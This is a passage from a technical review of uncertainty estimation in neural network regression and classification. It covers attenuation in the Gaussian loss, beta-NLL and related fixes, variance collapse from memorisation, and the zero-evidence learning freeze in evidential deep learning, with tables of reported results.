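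Whether this weighting is right depends on why the residual is large. A network might predict 30 minutes for journeys on each of two bus routes. Journeys on the first route take 27 or 33 minutes, equally often and for no reason recorded in the inputs. Journeys on the second route always take 33 minutes, but the network has not learned this yet. Every squared residual is 9, so both routes get a variance of 9. On the first route, the pulls on the prediction cancel out, as they should, because 30 is the best prediction. On the second route, they are all towards 33, and the variance of 9 weakens every one of them.

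In general, the average squared residual for an input is the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\mu - \hat\mu)^2}_{\text{poor fit}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true mean and $\hat\mu$ the prediction. The loss pulls the variance output towards the total. The sign of the residual distinguishes noisy data from data the network has not yet fitted, but squaring removes it.

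Even with a pull of only 0.33, the prediction for the second route would eventually reach 33 if nothing else interfered. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* describes the updates for large errors as vanishing, but they vanish only as the residual grows without limit. The damage occurs because many inputs share the same weights, so an update that improves the prediction for the second route but slightly worsens a well-fitted one meets a much stronger opposing pull.

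### A sine curve the network does not learn

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on data that a large enough network should fit easily. They generated points from the curve $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, one-fortieth of the curve's amplitude. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit after $10^5$ updates. With the Gaussian loss, it still had not fitted the whole curve after $10^7$. They averaged the results over ten random seeds and reported the same behaviour with other optimisers and architectures. Larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better, but most settings still failed.

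The network first learned roughly the best straight line through the data, with a variance that matched the large residuals. This state is stable because the errors above and below the line balance. The random choice of training batches can upset that balance, and the network then began to fit the curve slowly, starting from the left. The variance shrank with the errors in the fitted part. When the errors are about 0.01 in the fitted part and still about 0.3 elsewhere, a fitted point has $(0.3/0.01)^2 = 900$ times the weight of an unfitted one.

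Seitzer and colleagues express these weights as sampling probabilities. The Gaussian loss changes the prediction in the same direction as squared error would if high-variance points appeared less often in training batches. Equal weights would give each point in the sine data a probability of about $10^{-3}$, but in the badly fitted region the effective probability fell to about $10^{-5}$, so the network trained almost as if those points were missing.

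They also measured how much the response of the network's internal features to the input changed from place to place, which a network needs in order to bend its prediction. This variation grew in the parts of the curve that the network later fitted well and stayed low in the part it never fitted. Coarse features and low weights reinforce each other, because features that are too coarse produce large errors, and large errors lower the weight of the examples that could improve the features.

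The noise in these data is the same size everywhere, so a correct variance output would be constant. An engineer who took the trained network's variance as a measure of noise would conclude that part of the curve is unpredictable, even though the network trained with squared error predicts it well.

The same thing happened in a task with practical value. In ObjectSlide, a simple simulated environment, a network predicts how an object will move from its current state and an agent's action. Trained with the Gaussian loss, the network predicted easy examples very accurately and predicted high uncertainty on a long tail of difficult ones. Seitzer and colleagues found that the difficult examples were the most important to model, because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. On test data, the root-mean-square error was 0.0192 with the Gaussian loss and 0.0068 with the squared-error loss.

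### Restoring some of the lost weight

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose is called β-NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. It multiplies each example's Gaussian loss by a power of the predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \left\lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \right\rfloor \left[\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2\right]$$

The brackets around the first factor mark a stop-gradient, which means that training uses the value of the factor but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. This detail is essential. Without it, the loss for $\beta = 1$ would be $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\ln\sigma^2$, which is lowest at a variance of about 0.37 for every residual. With it, the gradients are

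$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial \hat\mu} = -\frac{r}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^{4-2\beta}}$$

The variance still settles at the squared residual, since the second gradient is zero there for any β. Only the strength of the pulls changes. If the variance matches the squared residual, the two examples from before compare as follows:

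| β | Weight on the residual | Pull at a residual of 3 | Pull at a residual of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gaussian loss) | $1/\sigma^2$ | 0.33 | 10 |
| 0.5 | $1/\sigma$ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (squared error for the prediction) | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$, where every example contributes a gradient of the same size, as it would if the loss were the absolute error. They compared the three options on several tasks. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the prediction, which is comparable only within a row.

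| Task | Gaussian loss | β = 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm picking up and placing an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |
| Energy use of buildings | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Yacht data | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| Depth in indoor photographs | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.378 |

The gains are large on the two tasks about moving objects and on energy use. On the yacht data the method did worse than the Gaussian loss, though its results varied widely between runs. Across twelve standard regression datasets that include energy and yacht, squared error had the best accuracy or tied with the best on all twelve, β = 0.5 on seven and the Gaussian loss on five. On the depth task, which is the closest to Kendall and Gal's own work, the plain Gaussian loss was only about 2% less accurate than squared error and gave a better likelihood than β = 0.5.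 Attenuation therefore harms performance much more on some tasks than on others.

β-NLL can protect the prediction without making the noise estimate worse. On a second sine curve, with noise that grows with the input, a network trained with β-NLL learned virtually the same uncertainty within the training range as one trained with the Gaussian loss. But part of Kendall and Gal's argument no longer applies to β-NLL. For any β above zero, its two gradients do not come from a single loss function, so a likelihood no longer determines how much weight an uncertain example keeps. Seitzer and colleagues accept this and leave the choice of weight to the designer, because they say it depends on whether the difficult examples are outliers or important cases.

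### Keeping the variance away from the prediction

Even at $\beta = 1$, the variance output can affect the prediction, because the two outputs usually share most of the network's layers and the gradient from the variance changes those layers. Stirn and colleagues, in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022), remove this influence as well by giving the prediction the gradient of squared error and stopping the variance gradient before it reaches the shared layers. The prediction then learns exactly as it would in a network without a variance output. They also built a version that predicts a Student-t distribution. In one experiment, this version was the only method with an input-dependent variance that could fit an isolated training point, which a network could easily treat as noise.

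Stopping the gradient can deprive the variance output of information it needs. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two inputs, one that determines the mean of the target and one that determines only how noisy the target is. Layers trained only for the prediction are not trained to keep information about the second input, and a variance output attached to the last layer cannot recover whatever they discard. In the paper's comparison of four jointly trained methods on ten molecular properties, the faithful method had the worst likelihood on all ten.

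*Beyond Homoscedasticity* goes further than restoring the lost weight. Its method, DUO, is for data in which some target values are rare, such as photographs of very old people in a dataset for estimating age. The loss for the prediction is

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \left(1 + w \lfloor\sigma\rfloor\right)\tfrac{1}{2} r^2$$

where $w$ is larger for rarer target values. A separate Gaussian loss, with the prediction held constant, trains the variance. Uncertain examples now pull harder than they would under squared error. With $w = 1$ and standard deviations that match the residuals, the pull is 12 at a residual of 3 and 0.11 at a residual of 0.1.

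This weighting makes sense for a clear photograph of an 80-year-old, where the network is uncertain because it has seen few such faces. But one of the paper's illustrations shows that the predicted uncertainty also rises for blurred photographs, and there DUO gives extra weight to errors that training may be unable to remove. Kendall and Gal's loss instead gives less weight to uncertain examples, which is a mistake when the network could still learn to fit them. The paper reports that DUO has the lowest errors on rare targets by two of its three measures, on two age datasets and one of protein variants. DUO also reshapes the network's internal features with a second training objective, so the gains may not all come from the new weighting.

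### When the network memorises the noise

A network can also report far too little variance. Many modern networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, including the noise. As a residual approaches zero, the gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the variance approaches $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is always positive and grows as the variance shrinks, so training keeps lowering the variance, faster and faster.

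Suppose a network memorises journeys whose times vary by about 3 minutes, leaving residuals of 0.1 minutes. The variance that minimises the training loss is then 0.01, which indicates almost no uncertainty even though the journey times are as noisy as before. On a new journey with a residual of 3 minutes, that variance gives a loss of about 448, whereas a variance of 9 would give 1.6.

Jordahn and colleagues observed this on a large scale. A network trained with the Gaussian loss to predict one energy level of molecules had an average test loss of 281. When they multiplied all its variances by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, the loss fell to −1.94. For estimating age from photographs of faces, the same correction lowered the loss from 27.4 to 3.37. One constant lowered the loss this much because the variances were often in the right order even when they were far too small. On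 two datasets of tabular data, where training stopped early, the variances needed much less correction.

These results suggest fitting the variance on data that the network has not memorised, as Nix and Weigend did in their second phase. Jordahn and colleagues first train the network to predict with squared error, then freeze it. They then use held-out examples to fit a simple linear variance output for each of several layers, because earlier layers may still contain information about noise that the last layer has discarded, and combine the distributions. The method had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 prediction targets, even though the jointly trained methods also had their variances rescaled on the same held-out data. β-NLL was best on the other three. On one molecular property, 200 held-out molecules were enough to beat the jointly trained networks. The method also works on existing models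 that are impractical to retrain, such as two models of atomic interactions trained on 100 million molecules.

Fitting the variance on held-out data corrects its scale but does not separate noise from poor fit. On the bus route that always takes 33 minutes, a held-out journey also has a residual of 3, so the fitted variance would still be 9.

Jordahn and colleagues disagree with Seitzer and colleagues about how common the first problem is. In their experiments, networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted about as accurately as those trained with squared error. The average error in age was 4.86 years with the Gaussian loss and 4.88 with squared error. On the molecular properties, the Gaussian loss did worse by about 7% in the clearest cases. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the likelihood on validation data was best. A collapsing variance makes that likelihood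 worse, so training may have stopped while the predictions were still improving.

That may explain some of the reported failures, but it cannot explain the sine experiment, in which the error stayed high through ten million updates. Network size is a more likely reason for the difference. Jordahn and colleagues study networks large enough to memorise their training data, and Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks fitted the sine curve better. If this is right, a larger network is less likely to report poor fit as noise and more likely to memorise noise and report certainty.

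### How much of the data counts as noise

The two failures are the ends of a range that Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, mapped systematically. They used one network for the prediction and another for the precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each network has its own penalty on large weights, which favours smooth outputs. With $\theta$ for the weights of the prediction network and $\phi$ for those of the precision network, they minimise

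$$\rho L + (1-\rho)\left[\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\right]$$

A higher $\rho$ puts more emphasis on fitting the data, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the total penalty falls on the prediction network. The result depends strongly on these two numbers:

- If both penalties are strong, the prediction and the variance are nearly constant.
- If the penalty falls mostly on the prediction, the prediction stays flat and the variance accounts for the variation in the data as noise.
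- If the prediction has almost no penalty, it passes through nearly every training point.
- If the precision has almost no penalty, the variance follows the individual residuals.

In a fairly narrow region between these extremes, the prediction follows the main pattern and the variance follows the noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained six networks at each setting on simulated data, four standard datasets and a climate simulation. They found the same arrangement of regions every time, with sharp changes between some of them, but the boundaries were at different settings for each dataset.

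They also prove, for idealised flexible functions, that both penalties are necessary. Without a penalty on the prediction, the prediction can match the targets and the variance can shrink towards zero. Penalising only the prediction isn't enough. Suppose the penalty forces the same prediction, 30 minutes, for every journey, and one journey took exactly 30 minutes. A flexible variance output can shrink towards zero for that journey alone, which lowers the loss without limit.

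The Gaussian loss determines a single best variance only for a fixed residual, and a flexible network can also change the residual. The same training data can therefore produce a detailed curve with little noise or a flat line with a lot of it, depending on penalties the designer chooses. In this respect the Gaussian network resembles an evidential one, whose regulariser sets the amount of evidence. With the Gaussian network, however, held-out targets can help the designer choose between the curve and the line, because whichever describes the data worse will tend to have a higher Gaussian loss on new examples. Wong-Toi and colleagues shorten the search by trying only settings where $\rho = 1 - \gamma$, so the designer varies one number instead of two.

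### Corrupted images and corrupted labels

Scott and colleagues tested whether a learned variance responds to noise added on purpose. Their federated study found that it missed random wrong labels. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the labels and adding random noise to the images. The variance output could in principle detect this noise, since it depends on the image.

On the measure used for the labels, where chance gives 0.5, the learned variance scored 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, so a noisy SVHN image usually had a lower variance than a clean one. The entropy of the class probabilities, averaged over repeated dropout passes, distinguished noisy images from clean ones better than the variance did, scoring 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on SVHN. The ordinary loss scored slightly lower, at 0.64 on both.

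With noisy training images, accuracy on clean test images rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Wrong labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.7% to 31.1% in the worst case, and none of the uncertainty measures could identify the mislabelled examples.

Scott and colleagues do not explain the reversed result on SVHN, but the design they tested may have contributed to it. That design follows *UDF-GMA* in using a small extra network to merge the learned variance with a dropout estimate, and the attenuated loss uses only the merged value. The loss does not require the merged value to rise with the learned variance, so the learned variance could fall when it should rise while the merged value still attenuates the loss as intended. The study is therefore a stronger warning about this kind of classifier than about Gaussian regression.

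### When a high variance means noise

In a Gaussian network with a well-scaled variance, a high predicted variance reflects only noise if the predicted mean already matches the true mean for inputs of that kind, because error in the mean then adds nothing to the average squared residual. If the predicted mean is still wrong, some or all of the variance comes from poor fit. The network can output the same variance in both cases, so an engineer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

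One check is to train a second copy of the network with squared error. If it predicts the examples that the first assigned high variance much better, as it did on the sine curve, that variance mostly reflected poor fit. If it does no better, the errors may be noise, or both networks may lack the capacity or training data to learn the pattern.

The signs of the residuals are another clue. Among similar inputs, noise produces both positive and negative errors, whereas the errors on the 33-minute bus route all have the same sign. Knowing how the data were produced can also settle the question, as it did for Nix and Weigend's laser data. The known rounding error there was far too small to explain most of the predicted variance.

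A low predicted variance also needs checking, because it can mean either that the targets contain little noise or that the network has memorised them. The residuals on the training data are small in both cases, but on held-out data they stay small only if the targets contain little noise.

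## Whether a network that withholds evidence can still learn

In a Gaussian network, a high predicted variance reduces an example's influence on the prediction but never removes it, whereas in an evidential classifier an example can lose its influence completely. Withdrawing wrong evidence makes the loss more sensitive to evidence for the correct class, but that signal reaches the network's weights only through the activation function that turns the network's scores into evidence.

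### From scores to evidence

The last layer outputs a score $z$ for each class, which can be any number, while evidence cannot be negative. Three functions are in common use:

$$\text{ReLU: } \max(0, z) \qquad \text{softplus: } \ln(1 + \exp z) \qquad \text{exponential: } \exp z$$

Suppose that there are two classes, the first is correct, and the network gives both a score of −2. ReLU turns both scores into zero evidence, so the vacuity is 1 and the 2018 loss is 0.67. Adding evidence for the correct class would lower the loss, at an initial rate of 0.56 per unit. But gradient descent changes the score, and raising the score from −2 to −1.9 leaves the evidence at zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is therefore −0.56 × 0 = 0. This labelled example contributes nothing to the update, even though the network's vacuity is at its maximum.

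The table shows how strongly the same example raises the score of its correct class when both scores are equal. The first three columns use the 2018 loss without its regulariser, and the last uses an ordinary softmax classifier with cross-entropy.

| Both scores | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.5 |
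| −2 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The softmax pull never changes because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. This property prevents a softmax classifier from expressing ignorance, but here it keeps the classifier learning.

An example can also reach this state during training. Suppose the network gives the correct class a score of −2 and the wrong class a score of 8, which ReLU turns into evidence of 0 and 8. Evidence for the correct class would help most, but its score is negative and gets no gradient. Training therefore lowers only the wrong class's score, and the 2018 regulariser speeds up this decline. Once both classes have zero evidence, the example produces no more updates. Updates from other examples change the same weights and may happen to raise one of its scores above zero again.

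### How far the theorem reaches

Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that an example with zero evidence for every class has zero gradient under all three losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered. They call the set of such outputs the zero-evidence region. They also proved, as a corollary, that the 2018 regulariser cannot help, because it leaves out the correct class and only reduces the evidence for the other classes.

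The theorem shows that learning can stop completely with ReLU. Softplus and the exponential never output exactly zero, so with them the learning signal only fades toward zero as the scores fall. A second theorem states that when no score is positive, the exponential gives a larger update than softplus, which gives a larger one than ReLU. At a score of $z$, the slope of the exponential is $1 + \exp z$ times that of softplus. This ratio falls from 2 at a score of 0 to 1.007 at a score of −5, so the exponential has almost no advantage over softplus at very negative scores, where the learning signal is weakest.

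The exponential has a clearer advantage when a network is confidently wrong. If the Dirichlet parameters are (1, 999) and the first class is the correct one, the gradient of the log loss on the wrong class's score is 0.001 with ReLU and 0.998 with the exponential.

To isolate this failure, Pandey and Yu trained a small network on four handwritten digits, using ReLU and squared error without the regulariser. Accuracy rose to 50% within a few iterations and stayed there. The network assigned zero evidence to two of the digits and was still doing so after 100 iterations, while a softmax network fitted all four. This run had no regulariser, so delaying the regulariser, as Sensoy and colleagues did, would not have prevented the failure.

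### A push towards the correct class

Pandey and Yu's repair, which they call RED, uses the exponential activation and adds a term that rewards evidence $e_j$ for the correct class $j$:

$$L^{\text{cor}} = -\lfloor u \rfloor \ln e_j$$

The brackets mark a stop-gradient, as in β-NLL, so the vacuity $u$ acts as a fixed weight. With the exponential activation, $\ln e_j$ is the score, so the term pushes that score up with strength $u$. This strength is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.2 when there are two classes and eight units of evidence.

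The accuracies below are percentages for the log loss. On mini-ImageNet, the network had one labelled example of each class. The weight of the 2018 regulariser differs between datasets.

| Dataset | Softmax | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 41.4 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
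| mini-ImageNet | 57.9 | 31.2 | 48.9 | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | – | 85.3 | 85.2 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

Most of the improvement over ReLU comes from changing the activation function, and the new term adds between 0.1 and 1.6 points. Its value appears when the regulariser is strong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same log loss gives:

| Weight of the 2018 regulariser | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | RED |
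|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 62.3 |

At a weight of 1, the full weight in the 2018 design, the exponential network is barely better than chance and softplus does far better. This does not fit Pandey and Yu's claim that the exponential has the smallest zero-evidence region. Their count of low-evidence training images does not fit the claim either. All 50,000 images had an average evidence of at most 0.01 per class with ReLU, compared with 48,318 with the exponential, 29,483 with softplus and 30 with RED. The second theorem compares gradients at given scores, and evidently does not predict where a strong regulariser will drive those scores.

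The original combination of ReLU, squared error and a full-weight regulariser scored 97.4% on MNIST, 49.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100. With RED and the same loss, the scores were 99.0%, 94.9% and 66.6%. The CIFAR-10 result without RED had a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. But ReLU doesn't always prevent learning, since with squared error and no regulariser it reached 95.4% on CIFAR-10, the same as softmax.

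Dropping the regulariser makes the network confident about nearly everything. Pandey and Yu found that without it almost all CIFAR-100 test images had low vacuity. A designer who wants vacuity to be informative therefore needs the term that drives examples into the trap, and RED makes stronger regularisation tolerable. When there is no regulariser to counteract, RED can slightly reduce accuracy, as on mini-ImageNet, where it fell from 57.1% to 56.3%.

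### Learning freeze

Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the problem more carefully as an "activation-induced learning-freeze behavior", in which gradients become extremely small when evidence is near zero. They attribute it to the combination of non-negative evidence and particular activation functions. They regard high uncertainty far from the training data as intended by design.

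Their generalised repair, GRED, applies the push directly to the correct class's score, so it no longer depends on the exponential. It also switches off once that score is positive:

$$L^{\text{cor}} = \begin{cases} -\lfloor u \rfloor\, z_j & \text{if } z_j < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They add a fourth activation function, which equals $\exp z$ for scores up to zero and $z + 1$ above. It has the exponential's slope at low evidence but grows only linearly at high evidence.

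On the four standard datasets, the repair raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points with each of the three activations tested (softplus, the exponential and the new one). On CIFAR-100, the exponential network's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.0%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The gains were much larger when labels were scarce. With a pretrained image model, 100 classes and a regulariser weight of 1, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 46.5% with one example per class and from 49.1% to 77.0% with five.

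The paper also modifies CodeFormer, a model that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing entries from a learned codebook of 1,024 image features. The original had a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.90 decibels, where higher is better. An evidential version with the exponential scored 21.46, and the same version with GRED scored 21.79. With ReLU the score fell to 6.62. The evidential versions beat the original only when the model blended its top entries wherever vacuity was high, scoring 22.27 with five entries and 22.33 with ten. This is a practical use of vacuity, but the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary CodeFormer that blends its own top entries, so part of the gain may come from blending alone.

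With GRED, calibration remained poor under a strong regulariser. On CIFAR-100 with a regularisation weight of 1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26.4 points with GRED and 1.6 without it. The gap without GRED was small only because that network's predictions were nearly uniform, so its low confidence matched its 34.3% accuracy. The GRED network was right about 70% of the time, but its confidence was far too low. Pandey and colleagues leave this underconfidence to future work.

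### Two shrinking gradients in evidential regression

Deep evidential regression has a separate output for the prediction $\gamma$, so an example can stop correcting the prediction, stop correcting the evidence, or both. Oh and Shin (2021), in *Improving Evidential Deep Learning via Multi-task Learning*, studied the prediction. Differentiating the Student-t loss gives the pull of an example with residual $r$:

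$$\frac{(2\alpha + 1)\,\nu\, r}{\nu r^2 + 2\beta(1 + \nu)}$$

Oh and Shin prove that this pull tends to zero as $\nu$, the number of virtual observations, tends to zero, however wrong the prediction is. For a bus journey with a residual of 3, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 9$, the pull is 0.33 at $\nu = 1$, 0.072 at $\nu = 0.1$ and 0.008 at $\nu = 0.01$. They connect the effect with high epistemic uncertainty, but it also requires a wide predicted distribution, which makes it essentially the same problem as in the Gaussian case. If $\beta$ falls along with $\nu$ so that $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$ stays at 18, the pull stays at 0.33, even though the epistemic share of the variance approaches 100%.

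On synthetic data with a sparse region, the evidential network missed the few points there and reported high uncertainty. That uncertainty accurately reflected the network's errors, but the network could have avoided them, since other models fitted the same points.

Adding squared error to the loss restores the pull. But the prediction and the evidence share most of their layers, and Oh and Shin argue that the two losses conflict when the likelihood is trying to raise uncertainty. They work out the squared residual above which this happens. In the bus example with $\nu = 1$ it is 9. Beyond the smallest such threshold $U$ in each training batch, their added loss grows in a straight line:

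$$L^{*} = \begin{cases} r^2 & \text{if } r^2 < U \\ 2\sqrt{U}\,|r| - U & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $U = 9$, a residual of 30 gives the added loss a gradient of magnitude 6 with respect to the prediction, instead of 60. This loss sends no gradient to the three evidence outputs.

The main test was to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins in three datasets. Each cell gives the mean squared error, then the calibration error.

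| Dataset | Original loss | With capped squared error | With plain squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 0.275 / 0.184 | 0.273 / 0.156 | 0.266 / 0.179 |
| Kiba | 0.190 / 0.077 | 0.181 / 0.066 | 0.176 / 0.081 |
| BindingDB | 0.704 / 0.018 | 0.694 / 0.015 | 0.637 / 0.027 |

The cap improves calibration but reduces accuracy. On BindingDB, it loses most of the improvement that plain squared error would bring. On nine standard regression datasets, the method's error, to two decimal places, was lower than the original's on six, higher on two and the same on one.

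*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the evidence output $\alpha$ instead. The network computes $\alpha$ as softplus of a score $z_\alpha$, plus 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the slope of softplus approaches zero, so the score gets no gradient from either the likelihood or the penalty on evidence, and the network's estimate of its evidence stops changing. The other softplus outputs also lose their gradient near their own lower limits. But the prediction can still change. With $\alpha = 1$, $\nu = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, a residual of 3 pulls it with a strength of 0.2, so the paper's conclusion that the network "cannot learn from samples in high uncertainty area" is too strong.

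Their repair is the term

$$L^{U} = -|r| \ln\left(\exp(\alpha - 1) - 1\right)$$

The logarithm undoes the softplus and equals $z_\alpha$, so the term pushes that score upwards with a strength of $|r|$. The test used noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$, with some networks deliberately started inside the problem region. With the term added, the network's uncertainty covered its errors whether it started inside or outside that region. This shows that the term can get a network out of the region, but not how often ordinary training leads into it. The term also adds another weight for the designer to choose.

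### What low evidence means after a repair

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why the ReLU network assigned almost no evidence to any of the 50,000 training images. Without a fix, low evidence may mean only that training got stuck. Preventing that could bring vacuity closer to its intended meaning.

Pandey and Yu want unfamiliar inputs to have zero evidence, but they object when the network still reports zero evidence for a training example after receiving its label. Their repair acts only on labelled training examples, though it also affects similar inputs. On CIFAR-100, it lowered average vacuity from 0.32 to 0.27 on familiar test images and from 0.77 to 0.76 on photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen. Vacuity separated the two sets about as well as before (0.883 against 0.880, where chance is 0.5).

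The shift can be larger for ambiguous inputs. For a two-class input with evenly split labels, the best vacuity was 0.89 under the 2018 loss with a full-weight regulariser. Adding the 2023 term with the exponential activation lowers this to about 0.36, because every example pushes up the evidence for its own label. In the 2025 version, the push stops at one unit of evidence per class, which gives a vacuity of 0.5. The data are the same in all three cases. With 100 classes, the 2025 version lowers vacuity much less, because one unit of evidence for the correct class still leaves a vacuity of 0.99.

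Pandey and colleagues study training dynamics, and call their work "orthogonal" to research on the interpretation and reliability of evidential uncertainty. Oh and Shin say that their added loss does not disturb the uncertainty estimate. The calibration results support this, although the loss can still change the evidence indirectly through the shared layers.

The change of meaning is most serious in the repair from Ye and colleagues, because its upward push on evidence does not fade as evidence grows and is stronger for worse predictions. The penalty from Amini and colleagues lowers evidence in proportion to the error. Ye and colleagues keep both terms, the penalty to regulate evidence and their own to solve the zero-gradient problem, but both act at every level of evidence. If the new term has at least the weight of the old one, the two together always push $\alpha$ up. For the bus journey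 with a residual of 3, $\nu = 1$, $\beta = 9$ and everything but $\alpha$ held fixed, the likelihood pushes $\alpha$ down with a strength of at most 0.22, so if the new weight exceeds the old by more than about 0.074, $\alpha$ rises without limit. The reported noise and ignorance both shrink towards zero while the prediction remains three minutes off. In real training the prediction would usually improve at the same time, but where it can't, because the journey times are noisy, the term pushes the network to report more evidence the larger its errors are.

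## Whether withheld evidence tracks gaps in the training data

The activation function, the regulariser and any repair affect how much evidence a network reports, so an engineer cannot tell from the output alone whether low evidence reflects sparse training data. Checking this requires cases where researchers know, independently of the network, how well the data support a prediction. For example, they can generate the data themselves or count how often each input occurs in a real dataset.

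### Comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens and colleagues used artificial data, so they could draw as many training sets as they needed for their reference distribution. Each input was a number $x$ between 0 and 0.5, and its label was positive with probability $0.5 + 0.4 \sin 2\pi x$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. For each of three training set sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), they drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary classifier on each, and recorded the probability that each classifier predicted at every $x$.

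The evidential network had the same two layers of 32 units, but its two outputs were the parameters of a Beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet distribution for two classes. It trained on a single dataset. If the spread of its Beta distribution accurately reflected what it did not know, that spread would roughly match the spread of the 100 ordinary predictions at each $x$.

With an outer loss and no regulariser, the network reported almost no uncertainty, even though the underlying probability remains quite uncertain after 100 noisy labels. A regulariser with a weight of 0.01 widened the network's distribution, but the result still differed clearly from the reference distribution. Jürgens and colleagues then measured the average distance between the two distributions for six weights from 0 to 0.5. They describe the distance as relatively high both inside and outside the training range,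 and this pattern changed little with the weight.

The comparison is harder to interpret outside the training range. There are no training examples above $x = 0.5$, so the reference there shows only how much the ordinary classifiers differ when they extrapolate. A network that reported complete ignorance there would be doing what Sensoy and colleagues intended, but its output could still differ greatly from the reference. The mismatch inside the training range is therefore better evidence against the evidential reading.

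Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. With an inner loss, the Beta parameters varied widely between networks. Gaps in the training data cannot explain these differences in evidence, because all 40 networks had the same gaps. Adding the regulariser reduced the variation substantially, but it did so by favouring an amount of evidence that depends on the regulariser's weight.

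The regression experiment used the curve $y = x^3$ again, with noise of constant size. The evidential network's predictions closely matched those of the reference networks, but its epistemic uncertainty did not match theirs. With an outer loss, the distribution over the mean shrank towards a single point, and regularisation did not correct this. With an inner loss, the results again varied widely between runs.

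Jürgens and colleagues used log losses and an entropy regulariser in both experiments, not the losses and penalties of Sensoy and colleagues or Amini and colleagues. The experiments therefore did not test the original methods exactly, but they show that the problems the non-identification theorems predict occur in trained networks of the same family.

### Changing the size of the training set

A simpler test is to add training data and see whether the reported uncertainty falls, as Kendall and Gal did for their dropout estimate. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) applied this test to evidential classifiers, dropout and ensembles in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They also required uncertainty to rise with model size, because a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways.

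Both requirements hold exactly in Bayesian linear regression. With $p$ uncorrelated input features, $N$ training examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ for each coefficient, the average epistemic variance is

$$\frac{p}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2}$$

If both variances equal 1 and there are 10 features, the epistemic variance is 1 after 9 examples and 0.1 after 99. Doubling the number of features doubles this variance.

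Fellaji and colleagues trained networks of five sizes on growing portions of three image datasets, from 0.5% of the training data to all of it, with each portion containing the smaller ones. They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, averaged over the test images. Mutual information is zero when the second-order distribution is a point mass and grows as the distribution covers more varied predictions. The table shows how often each method's epistemic uncertainty changed in the required direction.

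| Method | Dataset | Falls with more data | Rises with a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | MNIST | 92% | 6% |
| Evidential | SVHN | 88% | 15% |
| Evidential | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 6% |
| Ensemble | MNIST | 100% | 0% |
| Ensemble | SVHN | 88% | 17% |
| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 42% | 15% |

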